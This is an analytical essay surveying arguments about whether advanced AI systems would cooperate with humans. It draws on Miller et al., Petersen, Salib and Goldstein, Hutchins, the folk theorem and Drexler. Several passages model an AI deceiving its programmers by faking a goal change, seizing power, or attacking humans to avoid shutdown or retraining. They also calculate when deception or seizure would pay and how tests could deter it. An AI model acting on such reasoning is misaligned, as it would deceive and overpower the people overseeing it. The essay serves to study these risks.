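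Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, tell a story about a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers are afraid of it and could turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably see this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires. Later it realises that other people might turn it off too, so it gives one-third weight each to paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. When it becomes able to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

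Miller and colleagues argue that a machine can sometimes serve its current goals better by changing them than by keeping them and just behaving as a benevolent machine would. For example, a villain with a brain scanner might threaten to shoot you unless you change what you want. The machine should change its goals only if it expects that doing so will serve its old ones better. This is likely only if it cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals.

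The machine in the story would have preferred to keep its goals and fool the programmers, but it thought they were too likely to catch it. The payoffs from the seizure example show how high the chance of being caught must be to make faking the worse choice. Suppose a genuine change brings the machine 60. If it fakes the change and the programmers notice, it gets −50, and if they don't, it grows strong enough to take 100 without risk. With a chance *d* of being caught, faking is worth 100 − 150*d*, so the machine should make the genuine change if *d* is greater than 40/150, or about 27 per cent. This is the earlier threshold in another form, because a successful deception has the same result as a successful seizure. As the machine gets better at deceiving people, *d* falls and faking becomes more attractive.

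A genuine change of goals has a great advantage over cooperation for gain, because it can survive a shift in the balance of power. A machine that cares about people will want to go on caring, because people would suffer if it stopped. The machine in the story even searches itself for hidden code that might restore its old goals.

But a machine has this incentive only while other agents matter to it. Miller and colleagues consider three environments. A machine that is by far the most powerful agent around need not worry about how others treat it. One that faces a few other powerful agents will probably alter its goals somewhat. One that competes for survival with many equals may abandon nearly all its original goals in favour of goals that help it influence the others. They offer the last two cases as counterexamples to a strong version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, meant to hold in every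 environment. They add that their analysis does not weaken the case that such machines are dangerous.

The new goals need not be kind, either. Omohundro's example was a machine that gives itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers. A machine that changes its goals to reassure others also has no reason to reassure people who could never threaten it, the same people Gauthier's agreement left out.

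### Whether reasoning about goals leads to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) defends the idea that a machine might come to care about others simply by working out what its own goals are. He begins with the difficulty of specifying those goals. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long and can't hold any paper, and whether it counts if nobody can ever use it because all the paper and all the people have been turned into paperclips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so a machine with a complex goal would have to learn part of what the goal is.

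Petersen argues that a machine can learn a final goal by trying to make its goals and beliefs cohere, with all of them open to revision. People do something similar when they start with a vague wish to be happy and gradually work out what kind of life they want. The difficulty is that if the machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen thinks coherence can guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself.

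Coherence does not obviously make anyone good. Allan Gibbard pointed out that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. Petersen therefore adds an argument about personal identity, using Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen argues that her goals are incoherent because she is working against her future self, and that a coherent machine would cooperate with its future selves.

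Software, however, can copy and divide itself, so there may be no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate descendant that pursues the same goals. Petersen also sees no sharp line between the machine's past self and its designers. The machine would therefore interpret its goal in light of theirs, and could work out that they wanted paperclips people could use. Even a mad scientist who designed it to get revenge on a former boss would have inherited her goals from others. The machine would look for a coherent set of goals that took everyone's into account, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

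The weakest part of this argument is the step from a machine's future selves to everyone else. Day and night are different even though no sharp line separates them, and a machine could likewise give less weight to other agents' goals the more distantly those goals were connected to its own. Understanding why someone gave you a goal also doesn't commit you to sharing their purpose. People know sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet they use contraception without thinking they have misunderstood what they want. Petersen could answer that natural selection had no intentions to respect, but parents do have intentions, and children often know exactly what those are and reject them.

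Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, predicts that a superintelligent system would usually keep final goals that were bad for humanity, even if it was capable of moral judgement. This is plausible for a machine with settled goals, because it would use those goals to assess any proposed replacement. Petersen's argument is stronger for a machine that is still learning what its goals are. Dung also gives tentative reasons to expect intelligence and goals to remain independent in systems built with methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn a reward.

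Petersen recognises that his argument may not apply to simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the range of sizes, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal, and he says we would "still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because each of his premises is plausible but all must be true. Six independent premises that were each 82 per cent likely would have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true.

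### Waser's answer

In his 2014 paper, Waser answers a question he attributes to Fox and Shulman about what happens if humans are too weak to threaten the machine. He claims that many diverse agents outperform a single immense one, and that sociability will therefore always "eventually" become a stronger drive than sociopathy, even in such a machine.

In the seizure example, this amounts to saying that cooperation is worth more than 100. If it were, the machine would do better to cooperate however strong it became, so Waser has the right kind of answer. But he would have to show that what independent humans could contribute is worth more to the machine than everything it could take from them. Pointing to the benefits of diversity isn't enough, because a powerful machine might get those benefits by building many different machines.

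Waser also concedes that a badly designed machine could be sociopathic long enough to cause trouble, and that moral sense, not rationality, keeps humans in check. He therefore wants designers to give machines moral emotions that the machines cannot edit. He cites Eurisko, an early program that improved its own rules of thumb, as a warning about machines that can edit everything. One of Eurisko's rules earned nearly the highest possible rating by listing itself among the discoverers of whatever the program found valuable. Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, had to put some of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

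One of the unbreakable rules Waser proposes is that no machine should want to be without peers. In the example, this would stop the machine from seeking the power that makes seizure profitable. The rule is sensible, but a machine with other goals would not adopt it just by reasoning about its own advantage. This brings Waser's position close to Fox and Shulman's, since both make benevolence depend on deliberate design.

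### Uncertainty, witnesses and contracts

Even a very strong machine might have reason to cooperate if it could not be sure of its strength, but uncertainty does not always deter. If the machine thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 60 or 100 per cent, the average is 80 per cent, and an attempt is still worth 70. Uncertainty deters a machine that is especially averse to losses or suspects a trap. Suppose a third of the apparent opportunities to seize power are tests that the machine is bound to fail, and it succeeds in 95 per cent of the others. Its overall chance of success is then about 63 per cent, and an attempt is worth only 45. People could use such tests to deter the machine for as long as it could not tell them from real opportunities.

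Other powerful agents could deter the machine more reliably. If they saw it rob humans and then refused to trade with it, it might lose 50 in future trade, which would reduce the value of a successful seizure from 100 to 50. Cooperation would then be better even if the machine were certain to win, so gaining more power over humans would not make seizure the better choice.

However, the witnesses would have to care how the machine treats humans. They might conclude that it exploits the weak but deals honestly with equals, as in Goertzel's society with an overclass, and see no threat to themselves. Similarly, people who eat meat do not usually distrust one another in business. The witnesses have a better reason to object if any of them might one day be the weak party. Goertzel makes a similar observation about families, quoting a saying that the child you spank today will choose your nursing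 home. He notes that parents are much more capable than their young children, but that the difference reverses with age.

Institutions might also keep the peace by making promises credible. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model a conflict between humanity and a machine whose goals differ from ours. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans might attack by shutting the machine down or retraining it. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. These are the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs multiplied by a thousand, with attacking as defection.

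Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property. To see how this could help, suppose enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, and trade brings each of them an extra 400 a year while peace lasts. If each side gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, the trade is worth 400/(1 − 0.9) = 4,000. Peace is then worth 7,000 to each side, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. If the weight is only 0.75, trade is worth 1,600 and peace 4,600, so attacking is still better.

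Even when peace is worth 7,000, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace and war are both Nash equilibria, so each side needs to be confident that the other will choose peace. Courts could provide some of this confidence, for example by stopping the humans from confiscating what the machine earned. The machine's ability to change its own goals might provide more, if humans could verify the change.

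Salib and Goldstein's model covers a moderately powerful machine, one that humans still have some chance of defeating. A much stronger machine could attack without fearing a counterattack. If it could also do for itself everything people had been doing for it, it would lose little by ending the trade, and no court could enforce a judgment against it.

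## Hutchins's proposal for a moral code among agents with different goals

Salib and Goldstein's contracts depend on courts, and courts depend on rules that both sides accept. In *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, the middle part of a three-part essay, DeLesley Hutchins (2024) asks how humans and machines with different goals could arrive at such rules. In the first part, he doubts that people can fully control a machine more intelligent than they are. But he observes that people don't fully control one another either, and they still cooperate in nations of more than a billion. He therefore looks for a stable arrangement in which humans could live alongside machines that don't share their goals, and he adopts Curry's idea that morality makes such arrangements work.

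### The assumptions

Hutchins starts with five assumptions:

1. There is a group of intelligent agents that deal with one another and can negotiate.
2. Each agent has its own goals and generally pursues them selfishly.
3. Agents can cooperate, for example by trading, or defect, for example by stealing. The payoffs look broadly like those of the prisoner's dilemma.
4. Agents that consistently cooperate do better over time than agents that don't. The benefits, such as money, computing power and protection from interference, are useful for almost any goal.
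5. Each agent may follow a moral code, which it can describe to others and bargain over.

A moral code is a set of norms that restricts an agent's actions without fixing its goals. It can forbid some actions, such as killing humans, and require others, such as paying taxes, though the simplest code has no rules.

A strategy in game theory tells a player what to do in each situation, so agents with different goals usually need different strategies. But they can still follow the same moral code, just as a paper mill and a forest charity can both obey a ban on theft. Hutchins therefore hopes to find equilibria over moral codes instead of strategies. He leaves the idea informal, but by analogy with a Nash equilibrium, such an equilibrium would be a combination of codes in which no agent could do better by being the only one to switch.

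A ban on theft alone would not be enough, because with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs an agent that steals gets 5 instead of 3. Following the ban becomes an equilibrium if the code also requires agents to punish thieves and a thief can expect to lose more than 2. Hutchins argues more generally that free riders can exploit a code without enforcement, so the code must oblige its followers to detect violations and to punish or shun the violators.

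### Paperclips, profit and biodiversity

To show how agents might reach a common code, Hutchins imagines a group of three. The first wants to turn the universe into paperclips and has no moral code, so it will kill or subjugate anyone in its way. The second wants profit and sells goods only at prices its customers agree to. The third wants to preserve biodiversity and will do anything short of violence to achieve it.

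Hutchins calls the paperclip maker evil because its code permits killing and subjugation, not because paperclips matter less than wildlife. The other agents would be justified in eliminating it as a threat. It presumably knows this, so it could adopt a stricter code to protect itself.

The other two codes also need changes. A seller can get customers to agree by deceiving, blackmailing or addicting them, and can pollute the property of people who never bought anything. An agent that renounces violence can still steal or hack an election. So the group adds restrictions until all three agents follow the same code. Hutchins thinks the group will not keep adding restrictions indefinitely, because too many would stop the agents from pursuing their own goals.

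Hutchins expects a code that gives each agent as much ability to pursue its goal as is compatible with the others having the same ability. The paperclip maker would make as many paperclips as it can without interfering with anyone. He adds that the profit-seeker might sell it steel "while Agent 3 looks on helplessly from the sidelines."

Suppose a hundred hectares of forest lie on top of iron ore. A profit-seeker wants to mine the land and a conservationist wants it left untouched. However they divide it, neither can have more unless the other has less, so they cannot use the formula "the most freedom compatible with the same freedom for others" to choose a division. The conservationist could object even to an equal split, because a forest cut in half may lose most of its species, while half a mine still produces half the ore. Before they can apply the formula, the agents need to decide who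 owns what and which effects on another agent's goals count as interference.

### From a selfish judgement to a universal rule

Agents usually can't see one another's goals, so Hutchins has them judge actions. They do this in three steps.

An agent first asks whether a particular action was good or bad for itself. A killing may be good for the agent if the victim is its competitor, but bad if the victim is its best customer. The agent then generalises from many such cases to a simple rule about a type of action. Murder, for example, is usually bad for an agent in a cooperating group because it disrupts dealings with others. This judgement is still selfish, so to reach a moral one, the agent asks what would happen if everyone could take similar actions in similar situations. The action is good if that would generally help agents pursue their goals, and bad if it would generally hinder them.

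The last step comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. But Hutchins expects agents to disagree about details and have to bargain, as legislators do, rather than all reach the same answer by reasoning. An agent may accept a rule it dislikes because it wants the benefits of belonging to the group. If all the agents agree to be bound by majority votes, they have a democracy.

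Hutchins tests the procedure on well-known puzzles. Most people think an engineer may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but that a bystander may not push a fat man off a bridge to stop it. Both actions kill one person to save five. He says the difference is that the engineer is forced to choose, with an innocent person dying either way, whereas pushing someone off a bridge is what people would ordinarily call murder. If anyone could commit murder whenever they thought it would improve the world, the result would be chaos.

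However, innocent people also die either way in the bridge case, and steering a trolley into someone would also be murder in other circumstances. The verdicts differ because he puts pushing in a broad category and pulling the lever in a narrow one. The test applies to types of action, and any action belongs to many types, so whoever chooses the description can considerably influence the result.

### Letting codes evolve in a simulation

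Hutchins does not want to rely on thought experiments alone, because people are good at reasoning their way to conclusions they already like. He argues that human societies have in effect been running real experiments, as groups with better moral codes outcompeted others or had their codes copied. Repeating such experiments with advanced AI would be dangerous, so he proposes a simulation with simple agents.

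The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out too much for this purpose. Its players meet in pairs, so they can't band together against a cheat. They don't talk or belong to groups, and they all play for the same payoffs. Hutchins would replace it with something like a computer game, in which agents can trade, specialise, fight, communicate and form groups. Each agent learns by reinforcement to pursue its own goal. The experimenters write the moral codes in a formal language, so that a program can detect when an action breaks a rule and other agents can see the violation.

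Every agent is born into a group and gets that group's code. The agents learn quickly, each for its own benefit, while the codes change slowly as the experimenters keep and modify the ones whose groups do best. Suppose one code bans taking other agents' goods but has no rule about roads. Some agents may learn to block the road to the market and charge a toll. Trade then shrinks and the group falls behind another whose code happens to ban roadblocks, so the ban spreads. Hutchins wants the codes to evolve against agents that exploit their gaps, because an intelligent machine would also look for gaps in any rules people gave it.

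Hutchins assigns the codes because in 2024 he thought that negotiating over them was probably beyond the language models of the time and would be expensive to simulate anyway. This makes the experiment easier but leaves out part of his theory. The simulation could show which codes benefit a group whose members are all born into them, but not whether an agent free to refuse a code would accept it.

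### Ways the arrangement could fail

In the third part of the essay, Hutchins lists seven failure modes, most of which are ways his own assumptions could be false. He takes many of his examples from nations and corporations because they are the closest things we have to powerful non-human agents.

| What goes wrong | Why cooperation breaks down | His partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One machine becomes dominant before it has rivals | There is no group for it to cooperate with | Competing laboratories and many copies make this unlikely; train machines to deal with others |
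| The group splits | Agents deal mostly with their own subgroup | Trade between subgroups, and layers of government that bargain for their members |
| Some agents are far stronger than others | They can take what they want | Limits on private force and wealth, and equal votes |
| The government is too strong or too weak | It oppresses its citizens, or armed gangs overrun it | Elections, independent courts and a free press |
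| An agent is self-sufficient | It has little need of anyone else | Keep agents economically dependent on one another |
| Agents cooperate only for gain | They betray their partners when it pays | Build in empathy, or punish manipulation when others detect it |
| Some beings fall outside the group | The code gives them no protection | Draw the group as widely as is practical |

Hutchins considers the splitting of groups the main danger and blames it for the wars and atrocities of human history. In the repeated dilemma, cooperation needed a weight of at least 0.5 on the next round. If a machine puts the probability of meeting another machine again at 0.9, and of meeting a particular human again at 0.3, it has reason to cooperate with the machine and cheat the human.

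Hutchins gives several reasons to expect machines to deal mainly with each other. They can exchange information far faster than people can, and they do not share human concerns such as food, romance and children. At first they would need people for practical work such as maintaining data centres, but they would lose that reason to deal with people if the human share of the economy became small enough. He compares the machines to European settlers arriving in the Americas, who had far more power than the indigenous population and little interest in trading with them.

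His remedy is to arrange agents in layers, as people live in cities, provinces and nations. Each group has a government that can make agreements with other groups, while trade, religion and science also connect the groups. He admits that nations have been worse at cooperating than individuals. He thinks the United Nations resembles a failed state because it cannot tax its members or stop one from invading another, and its members have refused to give it those powers. Machines would face the same difficulty, since a common government could restrain the strongest groups only if those groups first agreed to it or lost a fight over it.

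Built-in empathy has a similar weakness, because an agent that removed it might do better than agents that kept it. Hutchins notes that empathy has nevertheless survived in humans, perhaps because most people avoid or punish those who lack it when they can recognise them.

Hutchins leaves the last row of the table unsolved. The universal test depends on what would be good for the group, so someone must already have decided who belongs. He uses animals to show why the test can't settle this. Animals' wish to live as they like counts against what people do to them only if they are in the group. Including them is better for the animals but not clearly better for humans, and what is better "for the group" can't be determined until its membership is settled. He wants the group to be as large as is practical, but says he cannot give a clear reason for this from first principles. He claims to have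 reduced the problem of making AI safe for humans to the problem of deciding whom morality should protect.

### How much can be stable

The list of failures mostly concerns arrangements that break down, but a stable arrangement can also be bad. The most relevant result here is the folk theorem, which describes the outcomes that can be stable when the same players interact repeatedly.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a general version of the folk theorem for players who discount the future. An outcome is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the usual prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, because a player who defects gets at least 1 whatever the other does. With two players, any individually rational outcome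 can be an equilibrium if both care enough about later rounds. The equilibrium is also "perfect", meaning that each player would have reason to carry out its threats if the other deviated.

Suppose one player cooperates in every round, while the other cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. The first player alternates between 3 and 0, an average of 1.5, and the second alternates between 3 and 5, an average of 4. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. If each player values every round at 0.9 times the one before, neither can gain by departing. The exploited player is most tempted to defect in an odd round. Defecting then would bring 5 at once and 1 in each later round, worth 14 in total, but keeping to the pattern is worth about 15.8. The pattern is therefore as stable as steady cooperation, even though one player gets far more than the other only because both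 expect it.

With more than two players, the theorem requires a further condition, because punishing someone can lower the punisher's own payoff, and punishers need a reason to accept that. In lecture notes on *Repeated Games*, Manea (2016) points out that a punisher has no such reason if they and the offender always have identical payoffs, because any reward for punishing would also reward the offender for offending. The condition is met when players' payoffs can vary independently.

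In research on cultural evolution, Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the problem the boycotters faced, which is that others can free ride on those who punish. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that a norm can overcome this problem if its followers also punish those who fail to punish. The norm might require people to share food or to wear uncomfortable hats. Once enough people enforce it in this way, each of them does best to obey and enforce it, even if it benefits neither the group nor anyone in it.

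This is easier when enforcement places little burden on the enforcers. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) observe that the burden of punishing, unlike that of contributing to the group, falls as offenders become rare, because there is hardly anyone left to punish. The threat of punishment can therefore maintain a norm with little burden on punishers when nobody breaks it.

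Experiments give some support to the "anything else" claim. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a game in which paying into a common fund lost money for both the contributor and the group. Players contributed more when they could punish one another, and ended up poorer. In most such experiments, contributions benefit the group, so punishment appears beneficial too.

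### A stable code that exploits one agent

A small example shows how a moral code could be stable and plainly unfair. Three agents, A, B and C, each make 10 in every round. Their code requires C to hand 4 to A and 4 to B. If C refuses, A and B must punish it. C then loses 9, and A and B lose 1 each. If either A or B fails to punish, C never hands over anything again.

| In one round | A gets | B gets | C gets |
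|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps what they make | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C pays | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| C refuses, and A and B punish | 9 | 9 | 1 |

C is better off paying, since 2 is more than 1. If C refused, A would have to decide whether to spend 1 on punishing C. Punishing would preserve A's income of 4 in every later round, worth 4*w*/(1 − *w*), where *w* is again the weight on the next round. It is therefore worthwhile if 4*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1, or *w* ≥ 0.2. The same is true for B. Even rather impatient agents would enforce the code, and enforcement costs them nothing as long as C pays.

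The code meets the folk theorem's condition because C gets more than 1, the payoff A and B could force it down to. That condition does not depend on the 10 C would get if they left it alone. Gauthier's proviso would forbid the transfers because they leave C worse off than it would be without A and B.

The code can take most of C's harvest even when cooperation benefits everyone who takes part, as Hutchins assumed it does. The version above doesn't meet that assumption, because C would do better alone, so it may not count as cooperation. But suppose C can make only 1 alone, and makes 10 because A and B let water from their reservoir run through its fields, which they lose nothing by doing. Under the code, C still has to give up 8 of the 10, and if it refuses, A and B turn off the water. All three still do better than they would alone.

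### Would the universal test exclude it?

In the original version, where A and B use threats to take what C made by itself, the result depends largely on how the agents describe the rule. If the rule is "anyone may use threats to take most of what another agent makes", the code fails, since few agents could pursue their goals if everybody did this. Hutchins has a reason to prefer this description because he tells agents to leave out particular details when they generalise.

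But an equally simple rule would be "agents must hand over part of what they make or face punishment". That also describes taxation, which Hutchins approves of when the public benefits exceed the cost. So the agents need to include some details, and A and B can add others. They might propose that the weakest member of any group should support the rest. This rule names nobody and applies to anyone in the same position. If everyone followed it in groups of three like this one, two agents in each group would gain 4 and one would lose 8. The test is whether the rule would "generally help or hinder" agents, and it includes no way to weigh two moderate gains against one large loss.

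Hutchins also says the best codes are those with the highest expected value for individual agents. On that measure the exploitative code ties with keeping what you make, because the average is 10 either way. If A and B had better tools and could turn the 4 each received into 5, they would get 15 each and C would get 2, so the exploitative code would score higher, with an average of about 10.7.

He could exclude it by appealing to every agent's basic right to pursue its own goals, which he mentions when he describes how agents refine their codes. Losing most of what it makes interferes with C's pursuit of its goals, whatever they are. But he lists liberty and property among the rules he expects the universal test to produce. If the agents must already believe in C's rights to apply the test correctly, the test has not given them a reason to believe in those rights.

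Even if everyone agrees that the code fails the test, a self-interested A can carry on. The test identifies what would be good for the group, but A wants what is good for A, which is 14 rather than 10. Hutchins gives one practical reason for proposing universal rules, which is that other agents will agree to them more readily. But A needs only B's agreement, because the threat of punishment makes C comply. Hutchins describes agents as accepting a code voluntarily when its benefits, such as not being killed, outweigh what they give up. By that standard C accepts voluntarily too, since it gives up 8 to avoid losing 9.

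A would have a selfish reason to apply the test if its own choice determined what everyone else did. Douglas Hofstadter called agents "superrational" if they choose on the assumption that other rational agents will reason the same way and make the same choice. Two superrational players cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Hutchins rejects this as a foundation because it requires every agent to reach the same conclusion independently and does not allow for free riders. He is probably right, but he then needs another way to show that what is good for the group is also good for the individual agent.

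### When groups succeed at others' expense

The simulation would not reliably remove the exploitative code either. The group's total income is 30 whether or not C pays, and the better tools raise it to 32. If the experimenters measure a group's success by its total income, this group's code would spread.

Competition between groups can do more damage. Suppose every group makes 100 a year. If one group raids its neighbour, it takes 20 and destroys property worth another 30, so the neighbour loses 50.

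| | The neighbours are peaceful | The neighbours raid |
|---|---|---|
| **Your group is peaceful** | 100 | 50 |
| **Your group raids** | 120 | 70 |

A code that requires members to be honest with each other and to raid outsiders makes their group richer than a peaceful code would, whatever the neighbours do. If the experimenters keep the codes of the richest groups, raiding will spread until every group raids and has 70. This is another prisoner's dilemma, with groups as the players, even though the members of each group may cooperate with each other throughout.

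In the first part of the essay, Hutchins writes that if human morality evolved through competition between groups, its whole purpose was to advance one tribe against others. He wants the simulation to include groups so that researchers can study how they come into conflict. But the simulation selects codes by the same kind of success that would have made human morality tribal. The experimenters could instead score each code by its effect on all groups together, in which case two peaceful groups, with a total of 200, would beat two raiding groups, with 140. To do that, they would have to decide to count outsiders' losses, and Hutchins left that question of membership open.

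### What can be said for the proposal

None of this contradicts anything Hutchins claims to have proved. He writes that he "would like to show" that good codes are stable, and that gradually improving codes would lead to an equilibrium that humans consider good. The folk theorem helps with the first hope, because the outcomes it covers include generous ones. For the second, he needs a reason to think that agents starting from many possible equilibria will tend to reach the better ones.

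His best reason is that his agents can talk. An equilibrium only has to survive changes by one agent at a time, but agents that negotiate can change their behaviour together. In the example, C could offer A 5 in every round to stop helping B. A would then get 15 instead of 14, C would keep 5 instead of 2, and B would be back to 10. B might then offer A even more to resume the punishments, or offer C something to turn on A. If any two agents can gang up on the other, each might over time be the victim in about a third of the rounds. They would average 10, less whatever they spent on threats, bribes and punishment. All three would do better under a rule that nobody may take anything by threats, and each would have a selfish reason to ask how a rule would work out for whoever ended up in C's position.

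This has some historical support. Hutchins describes in the first part of his essay how the group that morality protects has widened from small tribes to, at least officially, all of humanity. He suggests that trade and the shock of the Second World War contributed, as did the rise of democracy, which let women and minorities demand rights in return for their obedience. Moral codes improved by most people's standards, and bargaining seems to have helped.

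In each case, however, the people who gained protection had something that others needed or feared losing. The argument about changing alliances also requires that C could help B punish A. If A and B are machines that C could never harm, C can still bribe one of them as long as C makes something worth having, but neither machine needs to worry about ending up in C's place. This is the problem of unequal power that Waser faced, and his own list of failures includes it.

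The simulation could still be useful to people who already have a standard for judging codes. They could score each code by how the worst-off agent in any group does, which would count the victims of a raid as well as the raiders. In the original example, the exploitative code would score 2 and its rival 10. The agents would keep looking for gaps, and the experimenters would learn which fair codes survive and which collapse. This is close to the "humble" role that Moore allowed evolution in ethics. The experimenters would have to supply the standard, and a machine that later had the power of A or B would need its own reason to keep to the code they found.

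## Abundance and selection among machines

In Hutchins's proposal, two strong agents might exploit a third because they could not have whatever it kept. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that this motive weakens when everyone can expect to have far more than they do now.

### A thousand times as much

Drexler starts with two parties that share a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but one party can still ruin the other by taking 90 per cent of the new total. If each began with 0.5 units, the loser would be left with 0.15. But if the stock grows a thousandfold, a party left with only 10 per cent has 100 units, two hundred times what it had before.

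For illustration, Drexler assumes that benefit rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount. On this scale, going from a fair share to everything adds little compared with going from today's holdings to a fair share. He adds that "greed brings risk", because trying to take everything provokes resistance. Each party therefore does best to aim for a division the others will find reasonably fair. He calls the outcomes in which all parties gain greatly "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

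Drexler has human parties in mind, such as the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. In his talk, he treats AI as a set of services that people use to produce more, not as a party with its own goals. His argument applies to machines with their own goals only if they value resources the way he assumes people do.

### When fighting pays

Suppose two agents have 1 unit each, and resources are about to grow to 1,000 units. An agent can accept 500, or fight for all 1,000 and keep only its original 1 if it loses. Let *p* be its chance of winning.

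If benefit is the natural logarithm of resources, 500 units are worth 6.21, 1,000 are worth 6.91 and 1 is worth nothing. Fighting is then better only if 6.91*p* > 6.21, where *p* is the chance of winning, so the agent needs a chance of about 90 per cent. If benefit rises in proportion to resources, fighting is better when 1,000*p* + (1 − *p*) > 500, which requires a chance of only about 50 per cent. With a 70 per cent chance of winning, an agent with logarithmic benefit would settle and an agent with proportional benefit would attack.

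The argument therefore depends on what the agents want. People get less and less from additional food or comfort, but a machine that wants paperclips is twice as satisfied with a thousand as with five hundred. Some agents may want both kinds of thing. The last column of this table describes an agent whose benefit is the logarithm of its resources plus one-hundredth of their amount. In every row, the agent can settle for half the total or fight for all of it, and it keeps 1 unit of resources if it loses.

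| Total resources | Chance needed if benefit is logarithmic | If benefit is proportional | If it is a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 85% | 49% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 50% | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 50% | 50% |

At first, growth makes the mixed agent more cautious. Later it makes the agent bolder, because the agent has nearly satisfied its logarithmic desires but still has another desire that never levels off.

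*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar point about people. Forethought expects the very rich to spend most of their resources on the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. These might be altruistic, as optimists hope, but they might equally be preferences for more years of bliss, more galaxies to own as collector's items, or larger works of art than a rival has. Billionaires today give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. If Forethought is right, abundance could eventually strengthen the motive that Drexler expects it to weaken.

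It also matters whether growth comes all at once. In his written version of the argument, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that the logarithm is a poor model over such a wide range. Most people would be much more eager to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, although the two steps are equal in the model. Drexler concludes that the parties must judge the outcomes from their current positions, effectively in a single decision.

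Suppose instead that resources double nine times, from 2 units to about 1,000, and the agents can fight at each step. At the first doubling, an agent whose benefit grows with the logarithm of its resources can settle for 2 units or fight for all 4, keeping only 1 if it loses. It needs only a 50 per cent chance of winning to make fighting worthwhile. The same holds at every later doubling if the loser keeps what it had before that step. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, this agent would settle if growth came in one jump but fight if it came in stages.

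The damage from fighting can deter even an agent with proportional benefit. If a war left the winner with 600 units instead of 1,000, the agent would need an 83 per cent chance of winning for war to be worthwhile. If it left the winner with less than 500, no chance would be high enough. The prospect of such damage gives evenly matched powers a good reason to keep the peace, but it would not deter a machine that could win quickly and with little damage, as in the seizure example.

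Some desires can't be met by producing more. The article says that vast wealth might make people care less about rank, since the poorest could live very well while the richest stayed ahead, but that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". Fear is a related difficulty, because one party may attack to stop the other from using its 500 units as weapons. Drexler thinks purely defensive systems could remove this fear even between unequal parties, though the article leaves most of the argument for this to further work.

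### Vallstrom's cooperative machines

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) argues that AIs subject to evolution will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. Like Curry, he regards morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. He describes foragers who find plenty of food on some days and none on others. If a forager shares a large haul, her companion survives and feeds her when their luck reverses, but if she refuses, she later starves with no companion to feed her.

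Sharing works here because the last part of a large haul is worth little to the forager who found it. Suppose she has 10 units of food, her companion has 1, and she gives away 4. If benefit is logarithmic, she loses 0.51 and her companion gains 1.61. Reciprocal helping can evolve if *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of meeting again, *c* is the helper's loss and *b* is the recipient's gain. Here that chance must be above 32 per cent. If benefit were proportional to food, she would lose exactly as much as her companion gained, and helping could not evolve this way however likely they were to meet again.

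Vallstrom predicts that cooperation will increase with wealth, other things being equal, and reports mixed evidence. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. People refuse unfair offers less often when the sum is larger. Vallstrom counts this as increased cooperation, but it may only show that refusing means giving up more money. When the recipient can't refuse, givers offer a smaller share of larger sums, and in some experiments people are less reluctant to lie when more money is at stake. In support of his prediction, he cites findings that wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, and that young American adults became more cooperative over 61 years.

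He also simulated players who divide a resource under diminishing returns. Offers settled at around half, or above half when the recipients contributed to the proposers' gains. But the program matched generous players with better partners, so the reward for generosity was built into the model.

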